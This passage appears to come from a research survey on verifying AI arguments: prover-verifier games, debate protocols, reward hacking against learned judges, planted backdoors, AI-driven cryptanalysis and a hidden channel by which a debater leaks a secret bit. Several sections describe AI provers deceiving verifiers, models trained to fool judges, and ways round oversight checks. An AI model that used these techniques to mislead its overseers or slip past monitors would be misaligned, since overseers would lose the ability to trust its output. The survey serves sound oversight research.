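Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a prover and a verifier together on two toy tasks. In one, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small cross in a 10-by-10 image. It could see only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. The prover's reward depended only on the verifier answering "yes", which made the prover helpful when "yes" was correct and deceptive otherwise.

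A verifier can do well in such training without checking anything, for example if the prover's messages happen to look different when the answer is "no". Anil and colleagues therefore froze the trained verifier and attacked it in two new ways, by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly to make the verifier output "yes". On the image task, the verifier scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A control verifier, trained with a prover that always helped, scored zero against both. The tables label these scores "precision", but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have zero precision, so the scores are probably the share of false claims rejected.

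Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier might still accept some false proofs that are hard to find. In their other task, the prover sends one of only 16 symbols, so trying all 16 would show whether any prover could mislead the verifier, but trying every message is impossible when the messages are sentences.

They also proved that, if the verifier has to choose its strategy first, the stable outcomes of the game are exactly the complete and sound protocols. Hammond and Adam-Day later showed that this result fails without restrictions on both players' strategies that limit the protocol's power. Allowing the prover only one message also limits the game to problems in NP. When the task was to decide whether two small graphs have the same structure, a single message from the prover didn't improve the verifier's performance, but a verifier that could ask questions learned the task almost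 perfectly.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, extended the game to language models solving grade-school math problems. A large model from the GPT-4 family played both a helpful prover and a sneaky one. Training rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The verifier was much smaller, with between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute in most experiments. In each round, the team trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, then trained a new prover against that verifier.

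In each of the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually produced wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, but it needed more training steps each time. To check that this didn't depend on one model playing both roles, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers that were only ever sneaky, using three different rewards and up to 8,000 steps. Two of the three attacks still fooled verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size until round 4. After the initial round, no attack succeeded against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size.

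The second result is weaker than soundness against these attackers, because the bar for a successful attack was high. For two of the rewards, the prover had to be wrong 95% of the time, and its wrong solutions had to score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. A prover that fooled the verifier on one problem in ten would have counted as a failed attack, although a 10% soundness error is large.

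Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the same model family as the helpful one, because people would use those models' answers. They say that even this limited soundness has no simple test, and that a fuller test would include attacks that use the verifier's internals. A larger verifier wasn't always better for training. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

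The attacks also worked on people to some extent. As the rounds went on, contractors who had 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions and better at judging the helpful prover's. The sneaky prover result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds but reached only about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) largely avoided such a gap by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a verifier could check it. With 7-billion-parameter translators and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, the system got 56.9% of problems right, against 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the older method. They ran two rounds, and the sneaky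 translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second. Kim and Lee took this as a sign that the verifier had become more robust. But this is a single comparison using the attacker from training, so it provides little evidence about how the verifier would handle other attackers.

### Longer conversations

In 2024, Hammond and Adam-Day also tested protocols in which the verifier asks questions. GPT-4o models argued about whether a Python program met its specification, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini decided. The faulty programs differed from correct ones by a median of seven characters. After eight rounds of fine-tuning both sides on their earlier exchanges, the best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

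Hammond and Adam-Day estimated worst-case performance by running each test case ten times and counting the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols did much better on this measure than the verifier alone. But it detects only errors that the verifier makes almost every time. A faulty program that gets past the verifier half the time would be counted only once in 1,024 tests. The provers also didn't train any further once the verifier was fixed, so the test included no provers trained against the final verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day list the lack of reinforcement learning as a limitation.

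A later test used newer models and a prover instructed to lie. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the right answer to each of 198 difficult science questions and had to defend a wrong one for up to 12 rounds. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't told about the deception, accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of runs. When the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model, the rate was 9.1%, a difference of six runs that could easily be due to chance. The prover had not been trained to deceive and got one attempt per question, so the best efficient prover probably does at least this well. The paper notes that these figures don't put an upper limit on what a prover that adapts to the verifier could achieve.

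### A prover that barely changed

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate, where the prover gains from errors in the estimator's probabilities. The questions were about passages several thousand words long. Both players started as copies of the same 1-billion-parameter model, so the prover had no size advantage. Larger commercial models judged the final subclaims. According to the abstract, the agents settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information.

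The measurements fit the second description much better than the first. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its outputs hardly differed from those of the original model. It often broke a claim into subclaims that had little to do with the claim. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in the sample debate it gave nearly every subclaim a probability close to one half. Results were similar for models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

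Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can learn. The limitations they list include simpler explanations, such as small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards. The prover also updated only once every five iterations, or 20 times in a run of 100. Because the search failed against an estimator that looks easy to beat, it provides little evidence about whether the estimator can withstand a capable liar. It does show that training can fail to find good strategies that exist according to a theorem.

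### A critic for the critic

The games above rely on problems with known answers, so that training can reward the sneaky prover for wrong answers. Mathematical proofs are harder to label. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier reads a proof written in ordinary prose, lists the problems it finds and gives a score. A verifier trained only to match the mathematicians' scores can earn full reward for giving a flawed proof a low score, even if the flaw it reports is made up. The team therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the score.

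Adding the meta-verifier's marks to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The true gain may be smaller, because the meta-verifier produced both quality figures and the verifier had been trained to get high marks from it. The extra check targets invented flaws, so it doesn't directly protect against real flaws that the verifier misses.

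This work did not train a prover to mislead, but it did train the proof-writing model on the verifier's score, and its search for solutions to hard problems tested the verifier heavily. The search began with 64 proofs per problem and added up to 512 in each of up to 16 rounds, always building on the proofs with the best scores, so it could produce more than 8,000 proofs for one problem. If false proofs that the verifier scores highly were common, such a search should have found them. Instead, human experts judged the model's solutions to 20 of 24 problems from three competitions to be complete. Those solutions had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks, and on the other problems the model could usually identify what was wrong with its own proof.

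This is encouraging evidence about a prover trained to write correct proofs. The training also rewarded the model for admitting its errors, so the evidence doesn't show what a prover rewarded for wrong proofs would find. Shao and colleagues' method of labelling new training data could even hide such proofs. In the last two rounds of training, a proof counted as correct if repeated checks revealed no genuine problem. The team found that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but a proof with a flaw that the verifier always misses would enter its training data labelled as correct.

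### Models trained on a judge's score

Most attacks on learned verifiers happen by accident, when a developer trains a model on a verifier's scores and the model is rewarded for wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. Researchers call the result reward hacking.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a 120-billion-parameter model as their standard of quality. They trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps, to get high scores from those judges.

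Every model trained against a judge without reasoning eventually scored high with that judge but poorly with the standard. Larger judges only delayed this. Models trained against reasoning judges scored well with both, provided the judge had learned from the standard's written reasoning. But inspection showed that the best of these models had learned to deceive the standard as well. On a public test of creative writing, a third judge, GPT-4.1, preferred this 8-billion-parameter model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

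The judges' agreement with the standard on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect, gave little warning of any of this:

| Judge | Agreement | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | fooled their own judge |
| The same, with written grading criteria | 89.7 | fooled their own judge |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | fooled their own judge |
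| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the standard | 85.9 | scored well with the standard too, the best by deceiving it |

An attack can fail because of when the search stopped or which model it started from. The standard's scores for these models rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, so a search that stopped at step 600 would have missed the most effective strategy. Among the three starting models, only the one based on Llama reached this level of success on the public test, so someone who had tried only the other two might have concluded that the stronger judges were safe.

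### Who decides what is false

Counting false acceptances requires knowing which acceptances are false, but the standard of quality in this experiment was itself misled. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the share of grading criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied and a stronger judge from another model family rejects. It warns that the stronger judge isn't ground truth. The measure doesn't count errors that both judges share.

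A verifier can also check the wrong statement. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model was trained on medical questions with a strong verifier. Frontier models judging by the written criteria preferred it to its untrained version on 85.8% of prompts, but frontier models comparing overall quality without the criteria preferred the untrained version on 78.4%.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided both problems by choosing a task for which a program can compute the true answer. A security rule allows or blocks an action based on ten features, and a model with 4 billion parameters has to name the features that explain the decision. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so the program can work out exactly which features matter. The team trained the model for 150 steps on each of several deliberately flawed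 verifiers and also recorded the true score, which started at 0.731.

| What the training verifier checked | Its own score at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, exactly | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Whether the named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the features that matter are named | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Only whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

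In the second and third rows, naming irrelevant features carries no penalty, and the model learned to name more of them. The verifier in the last row gave full marks almost immediately, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Training with the second verifier lowered the true score in all ten replication runs compared with training on the exact score. The drop was clear in seven runs, but its size varied.

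These three flawed verifiers are simple formulas, but Arunkumar and colleagues also trained against a language-model judge, and that run did no harm. They could predict which verifiers would cause damage by measuring beforehand how often each preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high. However, the training evidence for the language-model judge comes from only one type of run, which lasted 150 steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, on a different task, the decisive strategy appeared several hundred steps later than that.

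### Stronger and more varied attackers

More attackers make a failed search more informative, and some kinds of variety help more than others. Repeating the same search reduces the risk of missing a flaw by chance. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) ran the same training ten times on each of two sets of mathematics problems, with a 30-billion-parameter judge. Training collapsed into false acceptances five times on the first set and three times on the second. At that rate, a single run on the second set would have had a 70% chance of showing nothing wrong.

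After extra training to harden the judge, none of the ten runs collapsed on either set. With so few runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to further runs of the same kind, and reward hacking persisted in two other set-ups, one that trained a different model and one that used a different judge.

Making the attacker bigger is a less reliable way to test a verifier than it sounds, since an 8-billion-parameter model deceived a judge fifteen times its size. Changing the method of attack may reveal more. For example, Anil and colleagues adjusted messages directly, which doesn't depend on a prover finding the right message by chance. Attackers that took no part in training the verifier also make better tests, because a verifier can learn to recognise patterns in the messages of an attacker it trained against.

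Repairs raise the same difficulty. During the development of *Gaia2* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, an agent in training learned to get false acceptances from a model judge. An added check stopped this in later runs, which shows only that the agent didn't find another way to mislead the judge in those runs. Other methods restrain the prover and leave the judge unchanged. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model was trained on the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. Its real accuracy soon peaked, but its scores kept rising. Penalties that limited how training could change the model prevented the worst of this. They protect a developer's own training run, but a prover that someone else trains without them can still exploit the judge's mistakes.

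A failed search would be more informative if we knew how often such searches miss real weaknesses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where they plant a known bias in a judge and study how easily training discovers and exploits it. If a search finds nine out of ten planted biases, then finding nothing in an unmodified judge is fairly good evidence that the judge has no similar bias. It is much weaker evidence against other kinds of weakness, and researchers can plant only the kinds they have already thought of.

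## Whether limits on computation describe attackers of a natural-language verifier

Every attacker that anyone can train has limited computing power, so a guarantee against unlimited provers covers attackers that will never exist. Such a guarantee may also be unattainable for a verifier that reads prose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens, and it would be surprising if a trained network accepted none of them as an argument for something false.

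Cryptographers accepted this kind of imperfection long ago. Kilian's protocol has convincing "proofs" of false statements, but people can rely on it because nobody knows how to find those proofs. In their safety case for debate, Buhl and colleagues likewise call unbounded debaters unrealistic and look for a realistic notion of efficiency that still allows proofs.

These are good reasons to put some limit on the attacker. The usual limit is polynomial running time, which fits a trained verifier badly.

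### An attack that only has to print

A verifier with frozen weights that always gives the same output for the same input is a fixed function of the statement and the argument. If it accepts even one argument for a false statement, there is a program that prints that argument without any searching, in time proportional to the argument's length. If the verifier can read at most a million tokens, the argument is at most a few megabytes long, and a computer can print it in well under a second. Every reasonable limit on running time therefore allows this program, just as it allows one that prints a collision for a fixed hash function.

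Adding randomness to the verifier's decision doesn't help if the prover sends a single message. Each argument has some probability of acceptance, one argument has the highest, and a program can print that one. So for a verifier that reads one submission and decides, soundness against efficient provers is the same as soundness against all provers. The two can differ only if the prover has to respond to the verifier's random choices, such as the hash function that Kilian's verifier picks at the start.

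People who limit an attacker's running time are usually thinking of the search for a bad argument. That search may take a lot of computation, but the definition doesn't count it, and it only has to succeed once because others can reuse the argument it finds. For example, anyone who has read *From Accuracy to Robustness* can type the lone "{" that fooled its verifier.

### No hard problem behind the verifier

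To deal with fixed hash functions, Rogaway gave explicit instructions for turning an attack into a collision. For a learned verifier, the instructions would have to turn a persuasive false argument into a solution to a problem that experts have tried and failed to solve. Balcan and colleagues derive their guarantees by counting candidate verifiers, and Kirchner and colleagues get their evidence by training attackers, so neither group provides such instructions. Fooling a network that reads prose gives the attacker a false argument but nothing that helps solve such a problem.

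A developer could add a computationally hard problem, for example by requiring digital signatures on every source an argument cites. The signatures would be hard to forge, but the network would still have to judge whether the conclusion follows from the sources.

A learned verifier doesn't need a reduction to be trusted. AES, the most widely used cipher, has no reduction to a famous hard problem either, and people trust it because it is a small public design that cryptanalysts have attacked since the late 1990s without breaking it. A learned verifier could earn trust the same way, but it would have to stay frozen for years while skilled people attacked it in public. Developers tend to replace their models much sooner, and failed attacks on the old weights are weak evidence that the new ones are sound. The record so far is also poor, since models in ordinary training runs have learned to fool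 several judges within a few hundred steps.

### Polynomial time at a single size

Polynomial time describes how running time grows with input size, but a deployed verifier has only one set of weights and one maximum input length. Trying all 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens takes a fixed number of steps, so it counts as constant time, although no computer could finish. To claim that attacks take more than polynomial time, one has to define a family of verifiers and specify whether the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of the arguments grows from one to the next.

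Even a correct claim about growth may have no bearing on the sizes people use. The exponential time hypothesis held that deciding whether a formula with n variables has a satisfying setting takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above zero, even if each of its clauses has only three variables. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this is false. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its algorithm takes time

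$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. Anthropic released a proof of its own soon afterwards, and within about a month there was a simpler one, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Many results in complexity theory had assumed the hypothesis, but its failure does not speed up any practical computation. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the new algorithm with the best bound tries every possible setting of the variables unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The new algorithm also does not refute the weaker conjecture behind Goldreich and Håstad's limit on short proofs, that NP has no nearly polynomial algorithms, because the algorithm's exponent still grows almost as fast as n.

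### Hardness that protects the attacker

Limits on computation also apply to the people who inspect a verifier. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a classifier can plant an undetectable backdoor in it. Whoever holds a secret key can then change any input slightly to get the output they want. Without the key, no polynomial-time test that only queries the classifier can distinguish it from one trained without a backdoor.

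The holder of the key needs very little computing power, so limiting attackers to polynomial time doesn't exclude them. The hardness assumption helps them, much as the difficulty of factoring helped Alice when she claimed that N was prime.

### Cryptanalysis by AI models

Cryptography can still secure the parts of an oversight protocol that don't depend on reading prose, such as commitments, signatures and hidden spot checks. These parts rely on hardness assumptions, and in 2026 AI models began to find attacks on real cryptographic designs.

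Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw in HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and a faster attack on a shortened version of AES. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review, that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours, and that the designers withdrew the scheme from the US standards process. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) gives the time for a full attack on the smallest version of HAWK, and Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) describes the effect on a larger one.

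On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, the structured lattices used in the encryption standard ML-KEM. A newly formed panel of cryptographers had seen the algorithm beforehand and published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The table compares the attacks.

| Target | Earlier position | With the new attack |
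|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small test version | about 2⁶⁴ operations | about 2³⁸; one 96-core server recovers the key in under four hours |
| HAWK-512 | designed for 2¹²⁸ | at most 2¹⁰⁸ |
| AES-128 cut to 7 of its 10 rounds | impractical to attack | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
| ML-KEM-512 | far beyond practical reach | more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, far worse than older attacks |

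Only the first row is a practical break. For AES, Aumasson thinks it is perhaps more significant that the model found nothing stronger.

The last row is another example of how slower growth in an attack's running time may not make real systems easier to break. For lattices with a fixed number of components, the attack takes about n raised to a multiple of log n steps, where n is the size of each component, which is far slower growth than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by adding components. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) therefore advises people who already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now. CIRG expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*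 (2026) also advances classical algorithms by extending an earlier subexponential method to structured problems like the one underlying ML-KEM.

Protocols for AI oversight often rest on assumptions about how fast an attack's running time grows with the problem size, n. Most of Goldwasser and Kalai's schemes assume that a lattice problem called learning with errors is hard even for attackers with subexponential time. An attack whose number of steps is n raised to a multiple of log n would refute this assumption for the structured versions of the problem it covers, although it threatens no key in use. Goldwasser and Kalai use the unstructured version, for which Anthropic found no faster attack. They also require the problem to stay hard for an attacker that can query the oracle. This condition is easy to meet if the oracle is a lawyer, but if it is a stronger AI model that answers technical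 questions, somebody has to make sure it won't help with cryptanalysis.

A hard problem may also protect less than designers think. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to look for faults in published cryptographic schemes, with a researcher judging the evidence. Eight schemes failed at their stated parameters or did not meet their claims. Each fault was in the construction built on the hardness assumption, so the scheme broke while the underlying problem stayed hard. In one commitment scheme, a commitment could be opened to every message, so it would not bind a prover to anything.

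In most uses of cryptography, the attacker is not one of the cryptographers who tested the scheme, but in AI oversight the prover might be the best cryptanalyst available, and published attacks would show only part of what it can do. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. For an oversight protocol, the useful figure would be the effort spent by models at least as capable as the prover.

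### Limits that someone could measure

A definition could limit the attacker's resources relative to the defender's, instead of limiting running time in the abstract. Buhl and colleagues do this for prover-estimator debate by requiring that the estimator need at most a polynomial factor more compute than the prover. At a fixed size, we need to know the factor itself. To estimate it, one could train estimators with one, two, four and eight times the prover's compute and record how many false claims still succeed. Buhl and colleagues suspect that the constants or exponents could be high, because some arguments may need very large trees. A compute ratio also doesn't account for differences in what each side knows.

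A limit on queries and optimisation steps is closer to how attacks on learned verifiers work. The limit has to cover the search that produced the argument, because a program that only prints the finished argument makes no queries. One way to do this is to fix the attacker's candidate arguments first and then train a fresh verifier with new random choices. If each candidate has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of fooling the fresh verifier, the chance that any of 1,000 candidates fools it is at most 1%. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 independent trials without a false acceptance, and the result would cover only the kinds of candidates tested.

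This approach treats training a verifier like choosing a hash function at random, but two networks trained on similar data are far more alike than two random hash functions. If a developer secretly picked one of the eight judges in Iyengar's test, a third of the wrong answers would still each have at least a 75% chance of passing. The number to measure is the transfer rate, the share of arguments found to fool one verifier that also fool a newly trained one.

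The calculation also fails once the attacker can see the fresh verifier's scores, because the attacker can use each score to choose the next attempt. A developer would then need to measure how attack success changes with the number of scored attempts or training steps, and to enforce a limit on that number. The limit would be unenforceable if the weights leaked, since an attacker with a copy can run any number of queries in private.

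When checks are chosen after the prover has committed to an argument, an attacker who can predict them has a real advantage over one who can't. But the checks work only if a false argument fails a reasonable share of the possible checks. Developers would have to measure how many steps a prover must falsify to reach a false conclusion, and how reliably the verifier recognises a bad step it checks. If the checks stay secret from one submission to the next, as with Goldwasser and Kalai's private key, developers would also need to know how much each acceptance or rejection reveals about the checks.

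Formal languages remove the learned verifier from part of the argument. Lean's checker is a fixed program, and more computing power doesn't help a prover make an invalid proof valid. The formal statement must still be checked against the one people care about. Szeider compared the two for OpenAI's refutation and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker time bound than the paper's. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that only AI models had made this comparison for Anthropic's lattice papers when the papers came out. A developer who relies on formal proofs would need to know how often the prover's translations into the formal language are wrong, and how much of the argument stays in prose.

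Developers can also limit what an attacker gains from success. Buhl and colleagues consider an AI research agent that works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, sends out a paper and is then reset. The developers use the paper only if it is judged sound in each of several debates. Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, and ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research.

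Suppose a run has 5,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The agent makes five errors per run on average, and if they are independent it almost never reaches 30. But an average rate of 0.1% also allows five clean runs followed by one with 30 errors. Repeating the final debate has a similar weakness. If each debate independently passed a bad paper 10% of the time, all five of five debates would pass it once in 100,000 times, but a paper that exploited a bias shared by all the judges would pass every time.

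### False by whose standard

All these definitions need a set of false statements that is fixed independently of what the prover says during the protocol. If "true" means "the judge accepts it after hearing the prover", then any claim the prover deceives the judge into accepting counts as true, and every verifier is perfectly sound. In the contract example, the standard could be the lawyer's verdict on each clause before any AI model has argued about it.

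Buhl and colleagues use an imaginary procedure, M, as their standard. M writes out every possible argument and counterargument to the full depth of the debate and asks a simulated human judge about every branch. It is far too expensive to run. Their safety case has to establish that the debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true even after small disturbances. An accepted false claim requires at least one of these to fail, so

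$$\Pr[\text{accepts a false claim}]\le\Pr[\text{accepts, but } M \text{ rejects}]+\Pr[M \text{ accepts, but it is false}] .$$

Theorems about debate can bound the first term on the right. The second depends on people, and limiting the attacker's computation does not reduce it. If M is wrong about a claim, a prover can follow the protocol honestly and still win with a falsehood.

M could be wrong because an argument uses a word in one sense in one branch and in another sense elsewhere, so that each branch looks fine to a judge who sees it alone. In the physics debates, a debater did this with "displacement". Cross-examination, which prover-estimator debate doesn't include, can expose such a switch. M could also miss truths that people learn only from long experience, such as whether a research direction is promising.

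The simulated judge adds two more possible errors, because the simulation may not match real people and people may be wrong. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates and comparisons with known answers in fields like mathematics, but admit that the results may not carry over to other fields. They restrict their case to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, leaving out value judgements. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts.

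### A hidden aim behind correct verdicts

A protocol can get every verdict right and still let a debater do something its overseers didn't want. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe and the debater proves it, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The debate isn't about the cause, so nobody checks that suggestion.

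A simpler example in the paper is a search through a list for any marked entry. Several entries are marked, and the two halves of the list are labelled 0 and 1. A prover can send a secret bit by looking slightly more often in the half labelled with that bit. Every entry it returns is marked, so every answer is correct, but over many searches its choices reveal the bit.

Holland and colleagues then analyse doubly-efficient debate with a noisy judge, in which A states a probability for each step and B can object. A holds a secret bit and shifts every probability up by Δ if the bit is 1 and down by Δ if it is −1, on top of ordinary sampling error. The honest B objects only to gaps of at least 1/(2d), where d is a protocol parameter that equals 150 when the computation depends on a single judgement. If Δ is below 1/(16d), or about 0.04 percentage points when d is 150, A's chance of winning changes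 by at most about 1.3 points.

However, Holland and colleagues prove that information about the secret bit accumulates over T steps, growing at least in proportion to Δ²T until nearly all of it can have leaked. If each of 5.76 million steps should produce a 1 with probability 1/2, raising that probability by 1/2,400 adds about 2,400 ones to the expected total, while chance alone typically moves the total by 1,200. Someone who knew the honest probabilities could read the bit correctly about 98% of the time.

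This needs no extra computing power, and it violates neither kind of soundness, because both concern only the verdict. But the result is about a mathematical model, and it measures how much information the transcript contains, whether or not anybody notices or acts on it. Holland and colleagues did not test whether language models behave this way.

Their partial remedy lets B object to a steady drift over the last W steps as well as to a single bad estimate. An honest A still wins a true claim at least 60% of the time, while an A that shades by 1/(d√W) or more wins less than 1% of the time. A window of 256 steps catches shading of 1/(16d). If A shades half as much, the window must be four times as long, and A needs four times as many steps to send the same message. Longer debates therefore need longer windows, which give the verifier more work.

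The check also tests for drift in only one direction. A debater could shift some steps up and others down, in a pattern known to an accomplice, and keep the average near zero. Holland and colleagues therefore claim protection against the strategy they studied, not confidentiality for the whole transcript.

The debate safety case has the same gap. Its final check uses questions such as whether a research paper contains untrue claims, and Buhl and colleagues note that a paper of true but subtly misleading claims might pass. Debating the agent's individual actions while it writes the paper should help somewhat, but they expect to need other methods for errors that do damage only in combination.
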